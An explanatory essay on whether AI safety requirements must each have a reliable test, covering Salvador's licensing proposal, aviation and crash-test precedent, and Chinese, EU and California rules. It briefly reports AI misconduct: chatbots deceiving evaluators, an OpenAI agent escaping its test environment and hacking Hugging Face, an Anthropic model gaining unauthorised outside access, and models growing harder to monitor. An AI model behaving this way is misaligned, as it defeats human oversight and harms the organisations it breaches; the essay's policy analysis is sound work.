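# Demonstrable requirements in AI regulation: can each safety requirement be tied to a reliable test?

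## The argument that every safety requirement needs a reliable test

In AI regulation, a safety requirement is a condition that a model must meet before its developer releases it or while people are using it. A rule might require a model to refuse to help people break into computers, or to treat job applicants alike regardless of race. Developers and regulators check whether a model meets such a condition by running tests, called evaluations, in which they give the model questions or tasks and score its answers. Good tests exist for some conditions and only poor ones for others, and nobody has a test for a few conditions that legislators would very much like to impose.

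Some writers hold that a requirement belongs in a rulebook only if a test exists that reliably passes the models that meet it and fails those that do not. Cole Salvador makes this argument briefly in *Certified Safe* (2024), a long proposal for licensing the most capable AI models. He writes that aircraft certification works only because every item on the regulator's list corresponds to experimental results. He concludes that each requirement for AI should have a test with "high sensitivity and specificity", and that requirements without one are "untenable as they cannot be reliably substantiated". This principle would have large consequences, and several steps in the argument for it need filling in.

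### Approval regulation

Salvador's proposal is a form of approval regulation, under which a firm may not sell a product, and sometimes may not even develop it, until a regulator approves it based on evidence from experiments. American drug law works this way because of a disaster in 1937. The company S.E. Massengill checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance of a new liquid form of a strep drug, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained a compound used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and in 1962 it added a requirement for clinical trials of safety and effectiveness. Similarly, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design for production only after agreeing a set of ground and flight tests with the manufacturer and verifying the results.

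Salvador transfers the aircraft procedure to AI. His imaginary regulator, the Federal AI Administration, deals only with models whose training takes more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. While the developer trains such a model, the regulator draws up a certification basis, the list of requirements that model must meet, and the developer plans one or more experiments for each requirement. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks them, repeating a sample itself. If the model meets every requirement and a final overall review finds no problems, the developer may release it. The decision to release therefore depends almost entirely on which requirements are on the list and whether anyone can tell that a model meets them.

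To show what a good list looks like, he quotes two lines from the federal aviation code. One concerns the climb after takeoff. From a height of 400 feet upward, "the available gradient of climb may not be less than" 1.2 percent for an airplane with two engines, or twelve feet up for every thousand feet forward. The full rule, eCFR's *§ 25.111 Takeoff path*, also requires the airplane to manage this climb with its critical engine shut down from a set point on the runway onward. To prove compliance, a manufacturer must either fly one continuous takeoff or assemble the path from separate segments, using the worst weight and thrust that occur in each. An assembled path must then be checked against real takeoffs to make sure that it is "conservative". The rule is meant to make any remaining error more likely to fail a good airplane than to pass a bad one.

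The other line requires the energy supply for emergency lights to provide "the required level of illumination for at least 10 minutes" in the worst surrounding conditions after an emergency landing. Neighbouring lines set the levels. In the copy of the rule that LegalFix hosts, one level is 0.03 foot-candle, a very dim light, at the spot on the ground where an evacuee first lands. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) also requires exit signs in airplanes with ten or more passenger seats to have red letters at least an inch and a half high on an illuminated white background. An inspector could check most of these requirements with a stopwatch, a light meter and a ruler.

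### What makes a test reliable

Tests of AI models are less reliable. A model can answer the same question differently at different times, and no test covers everything a user might type. A test can therefore pass a model that doesn't meet the requirement or fail one that does, which is why Salvador asks for two separate qualities in a test.

Call a model compliant if it truly meets the requirement, whatever any test shows. The sensitivity of a test is the share of compliant models that it passes. Its specificity is the share of non-compliant models that it fails. A false fail is a compliant model that fails the test, and a false pass is a non-compliant model that passes. Here is how an invented test might sort 100 invented models, of which 80 are compliant:

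| | Passes the test | Fails the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 76 | 4 (false fails) | 80 |
| Non-compliant | 4 (false passes) | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The sensitivity is 76 out of 80, or 95 percent, so the rate of false fails is 5 percent. The specificity is 16 out of 20, or 80 percent, so the rate of false passes is 20 percent. The test makes four errors of each kind, but the false pass rate is four times the false fail rate because there are fewer non-compliant models. The test passes 80 models, and 80 models are compliant, so someone who looked only at these totals would think the test was perfect, even though it passes one in five non-compliant models.

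Neither sensitivity nor specificity means much alone. A test that passes every model has a sensitivity of 100 percent, and a test that fails every model has a specificity of 100 percent, but both tests are worthless. The two errors also hurt different people, since a false pass exposes the public to a hazardous model, while a false fail keeps a sound model off the market and costs its developer money.

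In statistics, sensitivity is the share of positives that a test identifies, so its meaning depends on what counts as a positive. Salvador counts compliance, so a true positive is a model that meets the requirement and passes. Most papers on AI testing count the hazard, as medical tests count disease, so a true positive is a dangerous model that the test catches. Under that convention, the invented test above has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, and its false positives are the four sound models that it failed. Anyone who uses a figure from such a paper in a rule written Salvador's way, without swapping the terms, will confuse the rate at which dangerous models pass with the rate at which sound models fail.

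### The argument step by step

With the implicit links filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. A regulator should approve a model only if it has evidence that the model meets every requirement on the certification basis.
2. Aircraft certification is effective only because each requirement on its list maps directly onto experimental results that show whether the aircraft meets it.
3. Certification of AI models will be effective only under the same condition.
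4. Experimental results show whether a model meets a requirement only if the test that produced them has high sensitivity and high specificity.
5. Some requirements that a drafter might want have no such test, and will not have one soon.
6. Therefore those requirements are untenable.

The "only because" in step 2's claim about aviation is too strong. Salvador cites a record of two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and the time he wrote, with over ten million flights a year. But that record is evidence for the whole system, which also includes factory inspections and the power to ground a fleet, so it does not show that matching lines to tests is the cause. Some examples in his own report also fit the claim badly. The FAA limits the expected number of casualties from a commercial space launch to 0.0001, about one casualty in ten thousand launches, and that number is calculated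 rather than measured through test launches. The FAA's certification handbook also provides for a "case" that leads from requirement to claim through several kinds of evidence, and aviation has a separate way of handling software that no one can test to the required level. The evidence supports a more modest premise, that in aviation most requirements have a direct test and the rest have something else that the regulator can check.

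Salvador acknowledges that Step 3, the transfer to AI, has a different difficulty. Engineers understand why an airplane climbs, but they understand frontier models, the most capable ones, far less deeply. Regulators also have decades of experience with crashes and almost none with large-scale harm from AI. He thinks it "hardly reasonable" to expect the precision of the launch rule. This could be a reason to insist on tests all the more, since there is so little theory to rely on, but it could equally suggest that good tests will be scarce and that a rule limited to testable requirements will contain few requirements.

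Step 4 is the strongest of the six, though it may require slightly too much. Suppose a test passes only 1 percent of non-compliant models but also fails half of the compliant ones. Despite this low sensitivity, a pass is still strong evidence of safety, and a regulator could approve models that pass while letting developers who fail bring further evidence. Protecting the public depends almost entirely on specificity, the share of non-compliant models that the test fails. High sensitivity matters for fairness to developers and for whether the regime can last, since an industry will not tolerate for long a test that rejects half of its sound products.

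### What "untenable" means

The conclusion is ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters more than any of the premises. Consider a requirement that a model must not deceive the people who oversee it. Such deception is a real concern, since Salvador cites experiments in which chatbots deliberately deceived their evaluators. Suppose that no test for this deception has tolerable error rates.

On a strike-out reading, "untenable" means that the requirement should not be on the list. The drafter deletes it, and a deceptive model that meets the remaining requirements gets approval. On a refusal reading, the requirement stays, and no model gets approval until somebody invents a test that can show a model meets it. The first reading leaves the public to bear the risk of the missing test, while the second puts the burden on the developer and everyone who would have benefited from the model.

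The sentence itself suggests that Salvador meant striking out, since it comes in a set of recommendations to whoever writes the list, and he remarks later that the limits of testing may "place constraints on the sorts of requirements" that the list can contain. But the rest of his scheme suggests refusal. When the regulator's board cannot verify that a model meets a requirement, he gives it two options, neither of which is to delete the requirement. It can request more experiments or arguments, or it can decide that the model does not meet the requirement in its current form. After such a decision, the developer may change the model or ask to release it in a narrower setting where the requirement does not apply.

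Perhaps the two apply in sequence, with untestable requirements struck out while the list is a draft and refusal applying once it is final. Much would then depend on the drafting stage, where a developer has a strong incentive to argue that a troublesome requirement has no adequate test. As some precedent for such pressure, Salvador recounts that in 2014 Boeing persuaded the FAA to exempt the 737 MAX from one requirement in its certification basis.

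He also does not hold to the strict version. A few pages after calling such requirements untenable, he concedes that some requirements for AI "will inevitably be somewhat abstract", and he lets developers meet them by arguing from many pieces of evidence together, much as engineers do in a safety case.

### How far he qualifies it

The footnotes add two further qualifications. The first is that a test need not exist yet, as long as it may "soon exist". Aviation allows for this through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design's unusual features. The Airbus A380 had 32 of them, covering among other things the stairways between its decks, and a new condition may need a new test. His example for AI is a model that is found, midway through training, to be able to use the internet on its own. The regulator might then add a condition that the model respect robots.txt files,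 in which website owners list the pages that automated programs may visit, and somebody would have to design experiments to test this. He does not define "soon", but his timetable roughly sets a limit. Developer and regulator write the list during training, which takes several months, and run the experiments right afterwards, so a test that is still two years away would come too late.

The second qualification is that Salvador gives no figures for "high" sensitivity or specificity. He says the thresholds may depend on context, in particular on risk tolerance (how much expected harm a regulator will accept for the sake of a model's benefits) and on "the general reliability of model behavior experiments". Letting them depend on risk tolerance seems right, but it fits poorly with his view that nobody can yet put reliable probabilities on most of the risks, because a regulator who cannot estimate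 the harm will struggle to say how many false passes are too many. Letting them depend on the general reliability of experiments is more worrying, because it seems to permit lower thresholds when all the tests in a field are poor, and those are the cases the standard exists to catch.

### The companion conditions

Salvador says requirements must be demonstrable, specific (as quantitative and direct as possible), and comprehensive, meaning that the full list is enough by itself to give high confidence that the model is ready for release. His example of a specific requirement is a low rate of harmful answers on BBQ, a published set of questions for detecting social bias in language models.

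Specific requirements are easier to test, but making a list of requirements comprehensive works against both specificity and testability. A low score on BBQ is easy to demonstrate because the requirement is practically the same thing as the test. But the public cares whether the model treats people unfairly in use, and it could do that in ways that no BBQ question covers. Salvador warns that very specific requirements risk leaving something important out "while presenting an illusion of safety assurance". He suggests that early lists lean towards broad principles until regulators have more experience. But broad principles tend to lack tests, so this advice is hard to reconcile with calling untestable requirements untenable.

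Striking out untestable requirements sharpens the conflict. In his scheme, agreement on a final list implies that a model which meets every requirement on it is ready for release. Each time a requirement is deleted because it can't be tested, meeting the list becomes slightly weaker evidence that a model is safe to release, even though every remaining requirement is sound. Anyone who accepts all three conditions and finds an important hazard without a test seems bound to conclude that no adequate list exists yet, which leads back to refusal.

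He acknowledges that regulators are not close to having such a list. He grades the obstacles to his scheme as "shallow", "deep" or "blurry", where a deep one needs significant further work if approval regulation is to succeed. He grades both writing the list and showing compliance with it as deep. Writing the list, which he calls basis specification, is "perhaps the most threatening" challenge. Drafters may not foresee a kind of harm that has never happened, or may assume that the worst harm so far is the worst possible. Several failures that the list covers individually may also combine in a way it does not cover. AI benchmarks also stop being useful within a few years, as models come to score near the maximum. Showing compliance is deep because the reliability of the tests remains in question. His most urgent recommendations include developing better evaluation techniques and starting on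 the list early. His argument therefore sets a standard for what a regulator would need, more than it describes what one could have done in 2024.

### Parallel arguments

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) had reached a similar conclusion by a different route. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, they attacked the draft of the European Union's AI Act for demanding a huge volume of documentation while failing to define "any level of testable quality requirements". They want every certificate to be based on three things: a definition of where the system will be used that is precise enough to allow random sampling, minimum performance levels based on a risk analysis, and tests of the finished system on fresh samples drawn independently of everything used in its training.

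Nessler and colleagues illustrate this with a knife that "learned" to cut on some apples, broccoli and ripe watermelons, but fails on one variety of apple, squashes bent cucumbers, and is nearly useless outside the kitchen. The useful question, they suggest, is how likely the knife is to fail while somebody prepares a meal in a private household in Europe, not whether its training vegetables were representative. The only way to find out is to sample such meals and count the failures. This explains where a test's reliability comes from, which Salvador's argument leaves out. Nessler and colleagues also call it a fallacy to certify a system on a fixed set of questions, since nobody could ever rule out that information about the questions had entered training, and this counts against Salvador's BBQ example. His suggestion that the regulator build up a private stock of experiments partly answers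 this objection.

Nessler and colleagues acknowledge that their method has limits. A random sample of typical questions predicts how a chatbot will treat typical users, but not what a determined person can get out of it by repeatedly rewording a request. They in effect drop the requirement to resist such attempts, and propose that the basic rule a law could impose on chatbots is that the system should not produce unethical output that the user did not want. That rule is testable, but it leaves out users who do want such output, which is the case regulators worry about most for misuse such as cyberattacks or weapons. Nessler and colleagues also think that no advance test can cover systems that keep adapting after release. They assign privacy and copyright to separate audits of how the developer handles and selects data. Such audits deserve more weight than the paper gives them, because some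 requirements can be fully checked by inspecting records, without testing the model. A principle that admitted only model tests would reject those requirements for no good reason. Readers should also know that Doms works for TÜV Austria, a certification company, and that the paper describes the company's certificate for AI systems as the only one on the market that covers the quality of the final product.

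*Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems*, an article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, has the bluntest version of the argument: "A requirement that cannot be checked will not provide effective protection." (A preprint, *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023), has almost the same sentence.) The article takes two checklists that governments use when buying AI, one from the World Economic Forum and one from Canada, and assesses what a qualified expert could verify today for each item, with mixed results. The Canadian checklist, for example, requires tests of training data for unintended bias. Experts can measure how often the people who labelled a set of traffic images disagreed with one another, but nobody can yet work out what a given level of disagreement implies for the safety of a car trained on those images. Some items are also not purely technical.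 Both checklists call for a "meaningful" explanation of a decision, and the kind of explanation that is meaningful after a refused loan may not be meaningful after a medical error.

The lesson drawn there is that researchers should develop AI systems that people can check, rather than that such items should be struck out or approval refused. As a research programme this is hard to fault, but it does not help an official who has to decide about a model this year. The slogan is also weaker than Salvador's conclusion. A requirement that no one can check in advance may fail to prevent harm but still be of some use, because developers can learn from it what the regulator expects and investigators can apply it as a standard after something goes wrong. This is a reason to hesitate before deleting the requirement, but not to accept a developer's assurance that the model complies.

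### What applying the standard involves

Salvador's robots.txt condition illustrates how much work a single requirement can take. To make "The model must respect robots.txt" testable, a drafter first has to specify which tasks and websites it covers and what counts as a breach. Someone then has to find out how often the proposed test is wrong, ideally by trying it on models already known to obey or disobey. If breaches are rare, a few dozen trials will probably show none even in a non-compliant model, so the tester has to work out how many trials are enough. Someone also has to check whether a model that behaves well on a test site does the same on the open web. The regulator has to decide how many breaches a model can commit and still pass, knowing that a stricter limit reduces false passes but increases false fails. If the test is still not reliable enough, the regulator has to decide whether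 to drop the condition, withhold approval, or accept other evidence.

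## Writing a requirement that a test can settle

Nobody can test a model against "The model must be safe", because two inspectors could watch the model do the same thing and disagree about whether it had complied. A testable requirement has four parts: the system under test, the test conditions, the measurement, and the limit for passing. The aviation rule on climbing after takeoff has all four, since it requires a twin-engine airplane with one engine shut down to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent. When a rule leaves out one of these parts, somebody has to supply it before testing can start, and that person decides part of what the rule requires.

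### From a goal to a testable sentence

Suppose a legislator wants AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software themselves) to be safe on the web. "Safe" could cover fraud, leaks of private data and break-ins, among other things. No single test covers all of these, so the drafter has to pick one hazard at a time. Salvador's condition, for example, is that the model must respect a website's robots.txt file. Such a requirement leaves out most of the original goal, and testing it cannot show whether the drafter picked the right hazard.

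The drafter then has to identify the system. A language model needs a browsing tool to open a web page, it usually works under standing instructions from the developer, and filters may block some of its actions. Changing any of these can change how often the agent opens forbidden pages, so the drafter has to replace "the model" with "the agent in its release version, with its browsing tool, standing instructions and filters".

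The conditions matter just as much. If the agent can finish every test task quickly from open pages, it has little reason to open closed ones, and even a careless agent will look obedient. The tester therefore needs tasks that the agent can finish from open pages but could finish faster from a closed one. The drafter must also decide whether the requirement still applies when a user tells the agent to ignore the file. Covering that case would make the requirement much harder to meet, so this drafter leaves it for a separate requirement.

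Breaches can be measured from the test website's server log, which records every page the agent requests, so nobody needs to rely on the agent's own account or a grader's impression. The drafter still has to decide whether an agent that opens fifty closed pages during one task has committed fifty breaches or one, and how to treat an agent that commits none because it declines every task.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example of such a counting rule. OpenAI had trained its model GPT-6 Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal in a capability test could hide an ability. OpenAI counted refusals as successes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails at 30 and refuses 40. It scores 70 percent under OpenAI's rule and 30 percent if refusals count as failures, for the same answers. Martino Lena calls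 the choice defensible, and it errs towards overstating the danger. For the browsing agent, the simplest remedy is to require it to finish most of the tasks as well, so it cannot pass by doing nothing.

That leaves the limit. "Never" is tempting, but no finite number of tasks can show that an agent will never do something, so the limit has to be a number of failures in a stated number of tasks. With invented figures, the requirement might now read:

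> The agent, in its release version with its browsing tool, standing instructions and filters, attempts 1,000 tasks that the regulator draws at random from a private collection. The agent can finish each task using only pages that the site's robots.txt file allows, but could finish faster using a page that the file disallows. The agent must finish at least 900 tasks, and the server's log must show requests for disallowed pages in no more than 2 tasks.

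A tester could apply this requirement without asking the drafter anything, but it is very narrow. An agent could meet it while overloading every site it is allowed to visit, or while reading copies of closed pages in a search engine's archive, where the test server would record nothing.

### The crash-test dummy in *Chrysler*

In 1972, an American appeals court had to decide how precisely a safety rule must describe its test. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 required every federal vehicle standard to be "stated in objective terms". Under that Act, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had issued Standard 208. From August 1975, the standard would have required new cars to protect their occupants without anyone having to fasten a belt, which in practice meant airbags.

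The standard seemed to have all four parts. It applied to vehicles built after a set date. It prescribed head-on and angled crashes into a fixed barrier at 30 miles an hour, as well as a side impact and a rollover. It also set limits, called injury criteria, on the forces that instruments in a dummy measured.

The weak point was the dummy, whose specification, J963, NHTSA had taken from the Society of Automotive Engineers. The carmakers argued that dummies built to J963 would not give consistent results, and the majority in the Sixth Circuit's *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972) agreed. The specification allowed the neck to be anything from very stiff to very flexible, which changed the forces on the head, and it left similar latitude in the chest and the construction of the head. A car could therefore pass with one dummy and fail with another, although both conformed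 to J963. The society's own subcommittee had recorded that J963 described a research tool and could serve only as a guide.

The majority took "objective" to mean that a test must give identical results whenever the tester exactly duplicates the conditions, that a rational procedure must make compliance "decisively demonstrable", and that the verdict must rest on measuring instruments "as opposed to the subjective opinions of human beings". It required this because the Act made manufacturers responsible for compliance, under threat of substantial penalties, and if a test was loosely specified, a manufacturer could not be sure that NHTSA would get the same result from the same car.

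In its defence, NHTSA promised a better specification later, which the judges thought obviously inadequate. It also promised not to hold a failed government test against a manufacturer if it concluded, after an investigation, that differences between dummies had caused the discrepancy. The judges called this "illusory", because it replaced a measurement with as many as three judgments by officials. They struck down the paragraph that prescribed the dummy, told NHTSA to write any new specification in objective terms, and delayed the airbag requirement until a reasonable time after that. Rhule recounts in a later paper for NHTSA that the agency developed new specifications and in 1973 created a separate part of the federal code to hold them.

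The judges also disagreed about whether a regulator can make manufacturers develop the test. The majority held that it can force them to develop safety devices that do not exist yet, but cannot make them develop the test for those devices at the same time. Judge Miller, dissenting, thought "objective" meant only that a standard must use measurable terms, as the injury criteria did. He argued that the test instrument could be developed later and that NHTSA could require the industry to help. He warned that the ruling would "postpone indefinitely" a device that promised to save many lives.

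*Chrysler* interprets one vehicle statute, so it does not bind writers of AI rules. As a guide to drafting, it supports Salvador's main point but is stricter about when the test must exist. Salvador would accept a requirement whose test will "soon exist", but the majority rejected almost exactly that. He also has the developer plan the experiments, which is closer to Miller's view than to the majority's.

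Taken literally, the majority's definition would rule out most tests of AI models. A model's answers vary, so a second tester can reproduce at most a failure rate, within some margin. Many tests also rely on a person or another model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that judgment is an opinion even when a model makes it. The robots.txt test avoids this second problem because a server log provides a measurement, as the instruments in the dummy do. Drafters should prefer such a measurement to a grader when they can find one.

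Salvador requires more than objectivity in the court's sense. The judges declined to decide whether the dummy was a poor predictor of what happens to a human body. A dummy with a precisely specified but unrealistic neck would give every laboratory the same result, and that result could be wrong every time. A test with repeatable results can therefore have low sensitivity or low specificity.

### What current AI rules specify

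China, the European Union and California all have rules for advanced AI, but these differ widely in how many of the four parts they specify. The most detailed is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services (GB/T 45654-2025). The EU's AI Act (2024) sets one group of duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, and another for general-purpose models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to companies that develop frontier models. The table sorts seven clauses by what each one specifies.

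| Named in the rule | Clause | Test | Limit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and limit | China: safe answers | At least 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | "not less than 90 percent" safe | In effect since November 2025, as a recommended standard |
| Test and limit | China: refusals | At least 300 questions from each of two banks | At least 95 percent refused in one, at most 5 percent in the other | As above |
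| Test only | China: hidden backdoors | Model "regularly inspected" | None | As above |
| Test only | EU, Article 55: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluation, including adversarial testing | None | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Neither | EU, Article 15: high-risk systems | None | "an appropriate level of accuracy" | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
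| Neither | China: accuracy of answers | None, only a check of documents | None | In effect since November 2025, as a recommended standard |
| Neither | California, SB 53: catastrophic risk | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | In force since January 2026 |

### China's question banks

The Chinese standard grew out of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), a technical document that the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released in February 2024. The document directed companies to assess a service by the methods it set out and to submit a report when they filed the service with the authorities. The Standardization Administration of China classes the 2025 version as recommended, not compulsory, but its introduction lists filing and registration among its uses, so a company that ignores it may have trouble getting a service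 registered.

The central clause requires a "qualified rate" of at least 90 percent, meaning that at least 90 percent of the model's answers contain none of 31 listed risks. These range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and "harming the national image" to age discrimination and invasion of privacy. An appendix requires a bank of test questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks that cover discrimination and violations of "socialist core values", and at least 20 for each of the other 14. The assessor must update the bank every month. People grade the answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random, and software such as a keyword filter grades the answers to at least 1,000 more. The model must reach 90 percent in both gradings.

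Two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's history, customs and political system. Because the model has to do well on both, it cannot pass by refusing everything, just as the browsing agent cannot pass by declining its tasks.

The carmakers in *Chrysler* could still make their complaint about this standard, because it fixes the size and coverage of the question bank but does not supply the questions. Two assessors could write banks that both meet the specification, one with blunt questions and one with subtle ones, and the same model might pass the first and fail the second. The assessor also has to write the procedure for deciding whether an answer contains a risk, and "harming the national image" leaves much to opinion. The standard suggests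 that developers improve a model with a bank of test questions and then retest it, but it does not require a separate bank for the final assessment. A high score could then mean only that the model has learned the questions, which was Nessler and colleagues' objection to certifying a system on a fixed set.

The numbers also vary in legal weight. The 90 percent limit is in the main text, but the sample sizes and refusal percentages appear only in the appendix, which is labeled "for reference". The main text allows no margin of error on refusals. It requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and to answer all others.

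The standard is vaguer about qualities that are harder to measure. On accuracy, it requires companies to use technical measures to "reduce the erroneous content", and the assessor only checks documents to see whether such measures exist. The 2024 document also told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to attend to its possible use in writing malware or making biological weapons. That passage covered some of the gravest hazards but came with no test. The 2025 standard's requirements omit it and keep the hazards that have a question bank. The drafters may have had other reasons, but the strike-out reading of Salvador's principle would produce the same result.

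### Europe's duty to evaluate, and what the AI Office has asked for

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. No result counts as a fail, so a developer that evaluates a model properly and finds something alarming has met this duty. The article also requires the developer to mitigate the risk, but sets no level to which it must fall.

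Official protocols do not exist yet either. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models. It instead points developers to the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Martino Lena finds that the Code names the development steps at which a company must disclose information, but lets the company define what is relevant at each step. Companies must justify some choices, such as their criteria for accepting a risk, but can decide what counts as an adequate justification.

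Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It began by sending developers formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August and adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents such developers. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, counts more than 30 recipients and lists safety, security and copyright as the subjects, but dates the requests to 1 September.

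The EU AI Office has pressed OpenAI and Anthropic hardest because of two incidents during the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office judged the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. The Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents.

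By late November the Commission wanted more information, according to a report in the news outlet Rapporteur cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

All of these are demands for information, and none of the accounts mentions a score that a model had to reach. The Commission's public statements are much stronger. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Three days later he said that companies had to prove their services safe to operate in the EU, according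 to The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*. This demand is again close to "the model must be safe". Article 55 sets no limit, and the Code leaves most of the criteria to the companies, so neither they nor the Commission can work out in advance what would count as proof.

### "An appropriate level of accuracy"

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" but does not specify a test or a limit. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this leaves undecided, using the example of an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8 percent accuracy. If 2 of every 1,000 users have melanoma, an app that told everyone they were healthy would also be 99.8 percent accurate, but it would miss every case.

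The phrase has no definite meaning until somebody chooses the metrics, balances them against one another, chooses the data to measure them on, and sets a threshold. These choices supply three of the four parts, since the metrics determine how to measure, the data determine the conditions, and the threshold is the limit. Article 15 itself supplies only the system. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues stress that these choices are partly moral. For instance, plain accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm over a harmless mole as equally bad, though most patients would consider the missed melanoma worse.

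The Act does require the company that sells a system to list its metrics, justify them, and state the accuracy it expects overall and for relevant groups of people. But in most cases the same company also judges whether it has complied. The Act relies on harmonised standards, technical documents from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, to supply the missing detail. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard on accuracy to prescribe a procedure for choosing and validating metrics, and to leave the hard choices to companies and eventually to enforcement agencies.

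The standards are also late, which contributed to the postponement of the high-risk rules. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. That November, according to the trade body Leaseurope, the Commission proposed to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, with 2 December 2027 as the latest date for systems in areas such as lending. The European Union adopted the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, a few days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. Its second recital cites "the delayed preparation of standards".

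Standards were one cause of the delay, and European Parliament Research also mentions difficulties in setting up national supervision. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the final vote, gives the aim as preventing "legal uncertainty". The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. By October 2026 one harmonised standard had appeared, but it covers how a company should manage quality and will not help anyone decide whether a melanoma detector is accurate enough.

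Europe's legislators waited for the test, roughly as the *Chrysler* majority had told NHTSA to do. But they paused far more requirements than they needed to for that reason. One of the paused high-risk duties is keeping technical documentation, which an inspector could check without any standard on accuracy. A drafter who expects some tests to be late would do better to give each requirement its own starting date.

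### California's published frameworks

SB 53 leaves both the test and the limit to the developer. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they approach, among other things, "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and to follow it. According to Ziosi and colleagues (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they have much of the expertise, and it empowers government bodies to verify their claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

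An official can easily check that a company has published a framework and, with more effort, that the company follows it. But both checks concern the company's conduct, and a lenient framework is at least as easy to follow as a strict one. The developer writes the framework, including the threshold that a regulator would want to know about. SB 53 may still be a sensible first step, because it produces evidence that a later legislature could use to write its own limits. Ziosi and colleagues defend it largely for that reason.

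### Principles and rules

Some of this vagueness is deliberate. In 2024 Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues defended it in *From Principles to Rules*. They compare broad principles, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", with specific rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. They accept that rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but argue that rules go out of date quickly and encourage companies to satisfy the wording and forget the purpose. Principles suit a field where risks are changing, safety practices are still new, and developers are better placed than officials to improve those practices. Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend starting with principles, supervising closely how developers apply them, building up regulators' expertise quickly, and probably moving towards rules over time.

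The Chinese standard gives some support to the worry about box-ticking, since a company could reach 90 percent by writing easy questions. Salvador also wants early lists of requirements to lean towards principles. The EU was able to begin supervising general-purpose models in August 2026 without harmonised standards because it could rely on principles, whereas the high-risk duties were delayed by more than a year while everyone waited for standards.

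But someone still has to state what would show that a developer had met a principle. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that the broad requirements in EU product law should be precise enough for standards bodies to work from, and for companies and authorities to assess compliance when no standard exists. "An appropriate level of accuracy" is hardly that precise. If the legislature does not specify what counts as compliance, a standards body may do so late, or the developer may do so in its own favour. Otherwise an official will decide case by case, and a developer cannot know beforehand what the official will accept. The *Chrysler* majority disliked NHTSA's promised investigations for this reason.

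Schuett and colleagues have a partial answer, because their proposal includes close supervision, and supervisors can tell a developer what they expect. This works only if the supervisors know enough to form their own view. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups and researchers complain that the EU's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

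Martino Lena proposes a compromise in which the regulator would publish a list of the points in a model's development that require a value judgment. Developers would have to explain their decision at each point, but would not have to decide in any particular way. Outsiders could then see OpenAI's rule for counting refusals as a choice, compare it with other companies' choices, and contest it. This would improve on the present Code and give drafters much of the material they need to write limits later. But the explanations alone would not be enough for a regulator to decide whether to approve a model, because a developer can clearly explain a bad decision.

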